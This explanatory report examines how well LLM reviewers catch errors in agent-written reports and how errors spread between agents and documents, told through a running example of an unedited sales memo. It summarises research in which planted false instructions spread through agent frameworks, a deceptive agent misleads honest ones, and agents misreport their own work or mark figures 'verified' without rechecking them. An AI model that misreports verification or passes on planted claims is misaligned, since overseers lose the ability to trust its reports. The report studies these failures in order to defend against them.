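A program that adds up a report's regional sales figures gives the same answer every time, but it can't check whether a postponed order explains a fall in northern sales unless someone has written a rule for that. A second AI model can judge this without a rule, but it may get it wrong.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compared the two methods on agents that work with patient records. Ghafouri planted one error in each of 416 copies of correct runs, then tested six models that anyone can download and a program with fixed rules. The table shows the share of errors each method caught.

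| Planted error | Program | Majority of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required laboratory test | 100% | 95% |
| Reported an action that never happened | 100% | 90% |
| Misreported a value from the record | 70% | 35% |
| Used the wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Used the wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| All eight types of error | 71% | 87% |

The two methods together caught 97%, because each caught much of what the other missed. The correct runs had all already passed the program, so the experiment can't measure how often the program raises false alarms.

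The models did worst on misreported values, even though they had access to the correct ones. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a model had judged a run safe, and nine of them described a contradiction between the reported value and the record. In the sales memo, the equivalent error is a figure that differs from its query result. A few lines of code can compare the two, so a company shouldn't leave this check to a model.

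The models also needed the evidence behind the answer. When given only the agent's final answer, they couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of correct runs as faulty. With the full record, they flagged about 6% of correct runs. A model given only the finished memo can likewise judge little more than whether it sounds right.

### How many errors model reviewers catch

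Most measurements come from research papers in which experimenters planted errors. The results vary widely.

| Study | Material | Share of planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 errors in 10 psychology papers | 30% to 71%, depending on the system |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Papers from eight fields | 71.6% by the best system |
| *ProReviewer* | 115 papers with one error each | 27% by the best system |
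| Alharbi | 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers | 12.1%, or 22.2% with an instruction to cross-check |

The choice of model explains part of the spread. The best systems in Litvak's tests and in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5, while the best reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026) ran on a much smaller model. Alharbi (2026) used two older models in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* *ProReviewer* also counted an error as caught only if the final review listed it as a weakness, so some of the misses were errors the system had noted in its log but left out.

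Catch rates also depend on the type of error. The best system in Nguyen and colleagues' test caught 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers. The 11 systems in Litvak's test together caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing. Fox and colleagues found that model judges of clinical notes did little better than chance at detecting omissions, so a model reviewer would probably miss the lost customer too.

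High catch rates can come with many comments to sort through. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers to find 71 planted errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues put their AI reviewer online, users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, and false alarms were the most common reason for a dislike.

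One of the two best models in Ghafouri's experiment flagged 85% of the faulty runs and 3% of the correct ones. If a reviewing model had the same rates for each claim in the sales memo, where 2% of claims are wrong, it would flag an average of about 1.9 claims per memo, and only 0.7 of those would be errors. An editor could check two claims in a few minutes. If nobody edits the memo, a model has to decide whether to change the flagged claims, and it may replace a correct claim with a wrong one.

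*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) measured how often a reviewing model spoils correct answers. Two models that had each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly reviewed a third model's answers, of which 786 were correct. One reviewer fixed 93 errors and spoiled 66 correct answers, which left 813 correct. The other fixed 98 but spoiled 122, which left 762 correct, fewer than before the review. A company should therefore test how well a model reviews before choosing it as a reviewer, since its score for answering questions won't show this difference.

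### What a second reviewer adds

For the 40-claim memo with a 2% error rate per claim, a second reviewer's value depends almost entirely on whether it misses the same errors as the first. The table assumes that someone corrects every error a reviewer catches.

| Review | Errors that remain | Chance that the memo contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| One reviewer that catches 80% | 20% | 15% |
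| A second reviewer that also catches 80%, independently | 4% | 3% |
| A second reviewer that misses half of what the first missed | 10% | 8% |
| A second reviewer with the same blind spots | 20% | 15% |

With one reviewer, for example, the chance is 1 − 0.996^40, or about 15%. As before, these figures leave out omissions.

Real reviewers fall between the extremes. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the best model caught 71.6% of the errors and six models together caught 83.3%, so the five additional models found only 41% of what the best one had missed. At those rates, using all six models instead of the best one would reduce the chance of a flawed memo from about 20% to 13%. In Litvak's test of 11 systems on 100 errors, the additional systems did better, finding 22 of the 29 errors the best one missed. But if the 11 systems had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have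 found all 100.

Majority voting helped even less in Ghafouri's experiment. Ghafouri scored each model by the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of correct runs it flagged. The best single model scored 0.81, and a majority vote of six models scored about 0.85.

### Why models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both the writing model and the reviewing model may therefore leave fewer errors in the memo but make the reviewer more likely to miss those that remain.

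Other tests also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

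Similar training data is a plausible cause, since developers draw on much of the same public text. The writer and the reviewer of the sales memo may also share sources and instructions. If both read a database column called "sales" that actually holds orders, even a reviewer model from another company may not notice the error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that one judge made with high confidence. Three other models repeated them in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected. One possible reason is that all the models read the same written criteria, which pointed to the wrong answer.

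A faulty source can make a reviewer miss errors it would otherwise catch. In an experiment reported in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 citations of outdated documents from the texts alone, but only one of 24 when it also had a record that wrongly listed the documents as current.

The reviewer can also adopt the writer's mistakes. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) gives an example in which two models counted the prime numbers up to 31. The weaker model stopped its list at 29 and answered 10. The stronger model correctly answered 11 on its own, but when it reviewed the weaker model's solution, it copied the incomplete list and also answered 10.

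Zhang and Shrestha tested 48 pairs of models, with each model reviewing the other. On questions that the reviewer could answer on its own but the other model could not, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one. Review beat the stronger model working alone in only nine of 96 cases. The models were fairly small and mostly ran without extended reasoning, so current ones may do better. But Ghafouri also found that showing reviewers the agent's reasoning made them worse at detecting misreported values.

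It is harder to establish that models prefer their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested for this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), using criteria that a program could check. When an output failed a criterion, a judge model could be more than 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if it had written the output itself. On coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to do so, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. A panel of models from five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Epoch AI saw a similar preference in its tests of real work.

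Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation for many findings of self-preference. A judge's own wrong answers tend to be on questions it finds hard, and it may be bad at judging any answer to those questions. When they compared how a judge treated its own wrong answers with how it treated other models' wrong answers, only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. If they are right, using a different model as reviewer will help less than the evidence on self-preference suggests, because the second model may find the same questions hard.

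The second model may be more useful if it produces its own answer. Zhang and Shrestha found that a simple program that chose between two models' independent answers was 2.7 to 4.2 percentage points more accurate than having one model review the other's answer, at lower cost. For the memo, a second agent could calculate the 28 company figures from the general ledger, and code could compare them with the figures in the draft. The second agent has to work without seeing the draft, because telling a reviewer to commit to its own answer first didn't help when it could already see the draft.

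Agreement between two calculations doesn't prove that they are right. Bui and Mai compared two ways of producing a figure for each of 48 reports on electricity forecasts in Singapore. The two agreed on 43 reports, but each was correct on only eight, so at least 35 of the shared figures were wrong. Both figures came from the same small model's analysis, which could use the wrong statistic. Two AI sales agents would likewise agree on a wrong figure if both counted orders when the report needed a different measure.

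### A 35-page rubric with a missing question

A model reviewer usually works from a written rubric. One practitioner's account describes a 35-page review rubric with no check for who did what to whom. Suppose the sales memo says that a distributor cancelled its contract with the company, when the company cancelled it. The names, date and amount are all correct, so the memo could pass checks on those details and still mislead the CFO about what went wrong in the north.

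*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) reports a similar failure with a table of study data. The researchers deliberately swapped two columns and some rows, which put real entries in the wrong places. The model detected neither change, approved 40 incorrect cells, and cited page numbers as if it had found the entries there.

Adding a missing instruction can help. In Alharbi's experiment, one sentence telling the reviewers to cross-check numbers, figures and references nearly doubled the share of errors they caught, but they still missed 78%. A company that finds its reviewer overlooking reversed roles could add "check who did what to whom" to the rubric. It could then plant some sentences with the roles reversed to see whether the reviewer catches them, since the rubric's length is a poor guide to how well the reviewer would do.

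### Whether to trust the reviewer

The main arguments for model review are volume and consistency. A model can apply the same checks to every report, while a tired editor may skim the two-hundredth of the week. Ghafouri's models gave the same verdict on 93.4% of repeated judgements, and Litvak paid about 30 cents per paper for reviews by GPT-5.5. The best systems caught about 71% of errors, well above the 41% that managers caught in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, although the documents and errors were too different for a direct comparison.

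When there is a lot to review, a model can be worth using even if it isn't fully reliable. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) examined about 7,000 checks on 200 applications and found that 76% needed no manual validation. That share includes checks with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit, so somebody still had to read the results.

The opposing view is that readers would then have to trust the second model instead of the first. The New World's *Don’t worry* quotes the AI researcher Dirk Roeckmann, who says it is "not enough" for one non-deterministic agent (one that can produce different outputs from the same input) to review another. Non-determinism alone isn't a decisive objection, because human editors are inconsistent too, and two unreliable reviewers can outperform one if they miss different errors. The evidence that models miss many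 of the same errors is a stronger reason for doubt.

Someone also has to test the reviewer. *Cited but Not Verified* calibrated its AI reviewer by manually checking 50 to 100 of the reviewer's judgements. By the calculation Lijo used for drafts, finding no mistakes in 100 judgements would show only that the reviewer's error rate is probably below about 3%. That test is too small for a memo in which only 2% of claims are assumed to be wrong.

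The results suggest using ordinary code to check totals, required steps and whether the text matches the query results. Models are more useful for spotting wrong units, contradictions and sources that don't support a claim, especially across hundreds of reports. People are better at judgements that depend on a report's purpose or on what is missing from it. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other issues affecting a whole paper. People and models can also catch ordinary mistakes that the other misses. In a small test in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 found one of four errors that a human evaluator had identified, plus three that the human had missed.

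*DeepFact* (Huang, 2026) describes a way to combine human and model review. Specialists working without help correctly judged 60.8% of a set of research-report claims with known answers. A model that disagreed with a recorded verdict then had to submit evidence, and an auditor decided which was right. After four rounds, the specialists' accuracy on such claims reached 90.9%. An editor of the sales memo could work the same way, ruling on two disputed claims instead of checking all 40, but would still have to check separately for omissions.

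## What happens to an error after the report is sent?

Suppose the double-counted orders from the earlier example put northern revenue in the November memo at $4.6 million instead of $4.1 million. The plan was $4.3 million, so the north seems to be ahead of plan when it is behind. The CFO gets the memo unedited in early December. At that point only the CFO has the wrong figure, and one email could correct it.

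### From the CFO's inbox to the next memo

The CFO had set aside $200,000 for a promotion to lift northern sales. After reading the memo, the CFO cancels the promotion and gives the money to another region. If someone discovers the double counting two weeks later, correcting the memo won't recover money that the other region has already spent. The CFO also has little reason to look at the figure again, having already made the decision that depended on it.

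The CFO's office then writes in a board paper that northern revenue "reached $4.6 million, 7% above plan", without linking to the query behind the figure. A board member who doubts it would have to ask the CFO, who would have to find the memo and then someone who can read the execution trace. Few board members will ask, because the paper carries the CFO's name and they will assume the finance team checked it.

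An assistant saves the memo and the board paper in the company's shared document store. An agent preparing next year's sales forecast searches the store for northern revenue and finds two documents that give the same figure. Another agent uses the board paper to draft a hiring plan. To withdraw the figure, someone now has to find every document that used it, and searching for "$4.6 million" won't find a growth rate or a headcount calculated from it.

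In January, the agent writes the December memo. Its new query counts each order once and correctly returns $4.2 million, but the agent takes the inflated November figure from the previous memo. It therefore reports a 9% fall, although revenue rose by about 2%, and attributes the fall to the cancelled promotion. The CFO may restore the promotion because of a fall that didn't happen, though restoring it could still be the right decision.

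Research on agents' memory describes the same loop. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) explains that an agent can use a faulty stored record as an example for a new task and then store the result, which passes the error on to later tasks. According to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), a faulty rule that an agent has inferred can also shape its later work and re-enter its memory as part of a new rule. Errors tend to lose influence over time, but *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that they lasted longer when they entered through a system's long-term memory than through the conversation.

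Agents can also add errors to a correct document if they keep editing it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), the best models available in April corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. Newer models may do better, but a board paper that was correct in December could still be wrong by March if agents update it repeatedly.

### When two documents confirm each other

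Suppose the forecasting agent has instructions to verify every figure before using it. It compares the memo with the board paper, finds $4.6 million in both and marks the figure as verified. This is circular confirmation, checking two documents against each other when both got the figure from the same unverified source.

The two documents would match whether the figure was right or wrong, so the match is no evidence that the figure is right. If the figure had a 2% chance of being wrong before the comparison, it still has a 2% chance afterwards. The agent would learn much more by comparing the figure with the general ledger. If the ledger always matches a correct figure and a wrong one only one time in 20, a match cuts the chance of an error from 2% to about 0.1%.

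Failure-First's *Verification Hallucination in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a case from one small research project's own records. The project's agents shared two files, one for coordinating their work and one for official statistics. An agent entered the number of test results that a language model had graded. Later agents updated the statistics file with notes such as "verified against DB [database]". In at least one case, the agent had only compared the two files, which both took the figure from the same unverified source. Each update moved the "Last verified" date forward, so the figure looked recently verified even though no agent had rechecked it.

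A person eventually queried the database and found 10,944 graded results, not 17,311, and 6,342 still waiting for a grade, not 220. The two wrong figures add up to 17,531, only 1.4% more than the true total of 17,286, so an agent that checked just the total would have had little reason to suspect an error.

This is a single case in a draft policy brief, so it can't show how common the problem is, and the project also sells related services. The brief argues that agents can't detect circular verification from inside such a workflow. That seems too strong, because the project reconstructed what happened from the files' version history, which an agent could also read if someone told it to look for the original query.

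An error could spread through this chain without any agent malfunctioning in an unusual way. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that errors spread when agents build on each other's output, treat repetition as evidence and store unverified claims for reuse. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) likewise warns against treating agreement between agents as evidence that they are right.

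### How errors pass between agents

Most experiments on this question give false information to one of several agents that read each other's messages. Errors probably spread faster among these agents than through a company's documents, but researchers can count how many agents adopt them.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in six popular agent frameworks, each running a team of three or four agents. Every agent ended up relying on the notice in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth. Some teams included a reviewer agent, which did not reliably stop the spread.

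These rates are close to a worst case because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents normally follow. When they sent a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final output, although it did 47% of the time in one setting. When they presented the claim as company policy or as "verified by admin", it reached the final output 85% to 100% of the time in five of the six frameworks. The wrong revenue figure could similarly spread further once it appears in a board paper with the CFO's name on it.

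How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks where a coordinating agent directs several workers, an error from the coordinator reached every agent, while an error from a worker reached only 10% to 16%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. By its measure, errors grew 17.2 times when agents worked separately and the system simply combined their results, but 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work first. A coordinator can therefore contain other agents' errors but can also spread its own widely. Similarly, an error in a monthly memo can spread to the many documents that draw on it.

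Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, studied groups of five agents that had to work out where an object had ended up. Each agent saw only some of the object's moves, but together they had enough information to find it. When all five were honest, most of the group reached the right answer in 72.5% of runs. When one agent deliberately gave a false account, this fell to 14.2%.

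Deliberate deception is a harsher test than a mistake in a memo, but one variation is closer to the CFO's case. In it, the deceptive agent gave a false account and then left, much as a memo stays in a document store with no one there to defend or correct it. Honest agents kept repeating the account afterwards. A majority of the remaining agents reached the right answer in 37 of 120 runs, compared with 93 when the departing agent had contributed nothing.

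Agents can also correct each other. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of two or three models that took turns revising an answer about a topic such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. From one model to the next, 54.6% of the tracked claims became correct or less risky, while 7.3% got worse. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because the models also removed or spoiled some correct claims.

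The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 always went third, so the later scores may be better partly because Llama 3 makes fewer unsupported claims. A model can also correct a mistake about photosynthesis from what it learned in training, but no model learned the company's northern revenue that way. An agent that reads $4.6 million has to check another source to find out that the figure is wrong.

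### What stopped the spread

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested groups of three agents that all tried to answer correctly, although some had read a false passage. The table compares these researchers' attempts to limit the damage with those of Xie and Yan.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message (Xie and colleagues) | 32% of final outputs free of the planted error |
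| Software checks each claim and blocks false ones (Xie and colleagues) | 89% to 94% free of the error |
| Software checks claims but doesn't block them (Xie and colleagues) | 3% free of the error, compared with 2% with no defence |
| A sentence warns that the extra information may be unreliable (Becker and colleagues) | Up to 18 points more accurate when the agents voted and all had read the false passage |
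| Another agent lists unsupported claims just before the vote (Becker and colleagues) | No gain in accuracy |
| Three observers with no first-hand information join in (Yan and colleagues) | 90% fewer majorities for the false answer, but no more for the right one |

The third row comes from a separate test in which the researchers removed one part of their system at a time. It suggests that a company gains little from software that flags a wrong figure and sends the report anyway. But blocking the report takes more text processing. The strictest version used about 4.5 times as much per usable result as self-review did.

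The warning requires far fewer resources, and it caused no significant loss of votes when the passage was true. It helped less when only one of the three agents had read the false passage, because the other two could often outvote that agent. The final check before the vote probably failed because it came after the agents had given their answers. Speaking order also mattered. Other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

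### A simple model of spread

Suppose *b* later documents draw on each document with the wrong figure, and someone corrects the error in each of those with probability *c*. Each flawed document then produces an average of *b*(1 − *c*) flawed copies. If this number is above 1, each round of copying produces more flawed documents than the last. If it is below 1, the error gradually dies out. The total number of flawed copies after *n* rounds is the sum of the first through *n*th powers of *b*(1 − *c*).

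| Catch rate *c*, with *b* = 3 | New copies per flawed document | Copies after 3 rounds | Copies after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 1.77 | 10.4 | about 690 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 7.1 | about 170 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

If each document feeds three later ones, readers have to catch more than two-thirds of the errors for the spread to shrink. At the 41% catch rate from the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the spread would shrink only if each document fed fewer than about 1.7 others. A company can therefore limit the spread by catching more errors or by having fewer documents copy figures from each other.

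The model assumes that *b* and *c* stay the same, that each catch is independent of the others, and that a reader who finds the error corrects only that copy. None of these assumptions is quite realistic. The catch rate probably falls as the figure is separated from its source and seems more authoritative. If it drops from 70% to 50% and then 30%, three rounds produce about five copies instead of 2.4.

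The average also doesn't show how much documents differ. If nine documents in ten feed nothing and the tenth feeds 30, *b* is still 3, but most errors don't spread and a few spread very widely. The ten-round figures for low catch rates are too high for most companies, which would soon run out of documents that use northern revenue. A reader who finds the error may also warn others, which could remove many copies at once. The model also gives every copy equal weight, whether it is in a board paper or a forgotten draft.

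Xie and colleagues derived a similar threshold for agents that exchange messages. An error begins to spread if *βρ* is greater than *δ*, where *β* is the chance that one agent's message makes another adopt the error, *ρ* measures how closely connected the agents are, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the error in the next round. In one group where every agent read all the others' messages, *β* was 0.26, *ρ* was 3 and *δ* was 0.10. *βρ* was therefore 0.78, far above *δ*, and the error reached 76% of the agents. When Xie and colleagues used their software to block false claims, *β* fell to 0.05 and the error reached at most 17%. They describe the threshold as a guide for analysis, not a calibrated prediction.

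### Correcting and recalling a figure

The finance team discovers the double counting in February. Replacing the November memo would leave the board paper, the forecast, the hiring plan and the December memo unchanged. To find them, the company needs a record of which documents used which claims.

Someone has to create that record when each document is written, because the connection is hard to see later. The hiring plan doesn't mention the November orders query, so someone who reads a notice that the query counted some orders twice may not connect it to the plan. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with agents that published items such as software packages and could reuse the results of old checks. In long simulated chats, a user mentioned that something had failed, such as a security key that the packages relied on, but didn't name the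 packages. Agents with an ordinary memory published 62% of the items that this kind of failure had made unsafe, relying on records of passed checks that had been true when the agents wrote them.

The researchers then had the system store what each result depended on. If any of those things failed, the system stopped showing the result as a pass. The agents published 0.3% of the unsafe items and made 37% fewer checks than checking everything would have required. But when users described the dependencies in a different session from the check, the agents published 9.4% to 22.1% of the unsafe items. A company that tries to reconstruct the dependencies months later should expect to miss some. It could instead withdraw every figure from the affected period. In the experiment, cancelling all earlier results after any failure was just as safe but required 32% more checks.

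*MemShift* (2026) traces the idea to truth maintenance, a 1979 method in which a program withdraws a belief when its justification fails. The paper proposes recording the state of each item's sources, the version of the definition it uses and what wrote it. The definition matters for the sales memo because if the company switches from counting orders as "sales" to counting invoices in March, older figures need a new label even though nobody miscalculated them.

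A recall also has to distinguish between kinds of document. Under the rules in *MemTX* (2026), a system revokes a false belief, sets aside summaries based on it until it can rebuild them, and reverses actions where possible. It logs actions it can't reverse, such as spending money. It also can't repair anything whose origin nobody recorded. Some documents may not need withdrawing. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a conclusion if it has independent support, but doesn't count affected items as support for each other, which prevents circular confirmation.

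The method produced a correct new answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative. But when the agents used the repaired memory again, the failure came back 26.6% of the time, versus 12.1% for the alternative, which redid more of the work. The finance team should therefore check the next memo after a correction, because the agent may use the old figure again.

The company also has to notify everyone who received the memo, and the CFO has to notify the board. The notice should give the old and new figures, list the documents that used the old ones, and name any decision that someone may want to reopen, such as the cancelled promotion. The company should also mark the old memo as withdrawn and remove it from the files its agents search, because saving a corrected memo beside it isn't enough. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, fewer than 45% of the agents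 that had drawn on both the true and the false account voted for the right answer.

Labels on agent-written text can prevent some of this copying. A label on the November memo could state that an agent wrote it, that no person checked it, and that later agents should get northern revenue from the invoicing system. Failure-First recommends accepting a figure as verified only with evidence of a query to the original source, letting that status expire, and independently rechecking a random sample. If the agent had followed such a rule in January, it would have recalculated November's revenue with its new query and found $4.1 million. If it had reused the old query, however, it would have counted the same orders twice.

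## Who is responsible for a report that no person edited?

By February, the finance team has corrected November's northern revenue from $4.6 million to $4.1 million. The other region has already spent the $200,000 meant for the northern promotion, and the CFO has to tell the board that the December board paper was wrong. A board member will probably ask who was responsible. KPMG's *Agentic AI*, which introduces a guide for company boards, words the question as "who is ultimately accountable when an agent makes a mistake?"

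This question has four parts, which can all have different answers: who caused the error, who had a duty to check the report, who pays for the consequences, and who has to explain what happened. Suppose the data team began storing large orders on two rows in October, one for each delivery, and told nobody. The analyst who set up the agent in June hadn't told it to test for duplicates, and the agent didn't do so on its own. All three helped to cause the error, because any of them could have prevented it. Nobody had a duty to check the memo, because the company had dropped the editor. The company bears the cost, and the CFO, who has never seen the query, has to explain the error to the board.

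A finance manager who had edited the memo would have had a duty to check it and could have explained it to the CFO. The cause would have been just as complicated, and the company would still have paid. Sending a report unedited therefore mainly removes the person who would check and explain it. The agent is a poor substitute. It can write an explanation, but Smyth and colleagues found that agents often misreport their own work, and an agent has no job or money to lose.

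### A drug manufacturer that relied on AI agents

In late October 2025, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan. The company made homeopathic drugs, including one for shingles and one for genital herpes. It told the investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), which the agency sent to the owner on 2 April, Purolea had used AI to create its drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make a drug and what standards it has to meet.

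The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, or showing that it reliably produces drugs of the required quality. Purolea replied that it hadn't known about this legal requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. The FDA listed this as an example of overreliance on AI.

For the unreviewed documents, the FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a manufacturer's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. The rule doesn't distinguish between documents written by people and by software, so the FDA didn't need a new one for AI. Purolea had a duty to check the documents for accuracy and compliance, and it violated the rule by not doing so.

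Purolea had stopped production by the time the FDA wrote to it. The FDA said that if the company resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and approve any output or recommendation from an agent.

Purolea's use of AI was one problem among many. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas of the building. Purolea released finished products without testing them for microbes, didn't test its ingredients adequately, and accepted suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable. Its quality unit hadn't ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA also classed the shingles and herpes products as unapproved new drugs. The case therefore can't show whether unreviewed AI documents would have led to a warning letter at an otherwise well-run factory.

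The FDA's letter to Purolea is still unusual. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Earlier ones dealt with whether an AI system was a medical device that the FDA should regulate, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). The Purolea letter concerned a company's ordinary use of AI to write documents, which is much closer to the sales memo.

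The FDA made clear who had to check the documents, and it gave the owner 15 working days to explain the failure in writing. It didn't examine why the agent had failed to mention validation or whether anyone had asked about it, and the published letter doesn't identify the AI product or its vendor. The FDA also didn't decide who should pay. A warning letter sets out the agency's findings and imposes no fine, although the FDA warned that it could later seize products or seek an injunction.

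Just telling someone at Purolea to read the agents' documents might not have helped much. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the lawyer Kalie Richardson, who doesn't think the FDA objects to drafting documents with AI. She thinks the problem was that nobody had reviewed the output and that "no one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong". The validation was missing, like the lost customer in the sales memo, and only someone who knew the regulations would have looked for it.

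DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) concludes that a manufacturer can't delegate responsibility for compliance entirely to AI tools. That conclusion rests on drug regulations that already required a specific unit to approve specific documents. Even at a drug company, the rule the FDA cited would cover a pill's specification but not a memo about the pill's sales.

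### What executives certify when they sign the accounts

US securities law is closer to the CFO's own work. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (text on GovInfo) applies to the annual and quarterly reports that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The principal executive officer and principal financial officer must certify that they have reviewed each report and that, to their knowledge, it isn't misleading.

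The signing officers are also responsible for establishing and maintaining internal controls, according to the text of the law on Justia, a legal information site. They must have designed these controls so that other people in the company give them important information, particularly while the company is preparing the report. The officers also certify that, to their knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition "in all material respects", so a trivial mistake in the accounts would not make the certification wrong.

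The company doesn't file the monthly sales memo with the SEC, so nobody has to certify it, but the CFO might use it when preparing a report that does need certification. The double-counted orders probably wouldn't get into the accounts, because those come from the general ledger, which has the correct figure. The agent's explanation of why northern sales changed could more easily get from the memo into the quarterly report, which the CFO would then certify.

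The phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" limits what the CFO promises. A CFO who sincerely believed the agent's explanation hasn't knowingly certified something false. The duty to maintain controls is harder to meet with sincere belief alone. Suppose the company has stopped asking its sales managers for updates because the agent now summarises everything, and the agent leaves out the largest customer's notice. The CFO doesn't know about the notice because of a weakness in a system the CFO is responsible for.

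Responsibility for internal reports could reasonably work the same way. The CFO can answer for whether the company has a sensible way of producing and checking figures, but can't guarantee every figure an agent produces. Section 302 doesn't settle whether board members may rely on a paper based on an agent's memo, which depends on the company law that governs their duties.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

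The European Union's AI Act has a rule on human oversight, but it covers only "high-risk" systems. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for people's decisions.

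The sales agent does this, but a sales memo isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The list includes recruitment, workforce management, creditworthiness assessment and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The risk category depends on what a company uses the agent for, so the same agent could fall under the rule if the company also used it to decide which northern salespeople to keep.

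Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another delay, because the new dates don't depend on the standards being finished. High-risk systems already in use when the rules start will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

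### When a company must label AI-written text

The AI Act's labelling rule, Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). An organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text must label the text if it is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The organisation doesn't need the label if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its content.

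For this exception, the European Commission's (2026) guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. A spelling check, an editorial policy that exists only on paper, or a quick approval without serious attention isn't enough. Automated review doesn't count either, so a company couldn't avoid the label by having a second AI model check the first one's work.

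The exception also lapses if an AI system changes the substance after the editor has signed off. This could easily happen to a document that agents keep updating. If a finance manager reviewed a report on Monday and an agent rewrote two paragraphs on Tuesday to include new figures, the company would need another review or a label before publishing it.

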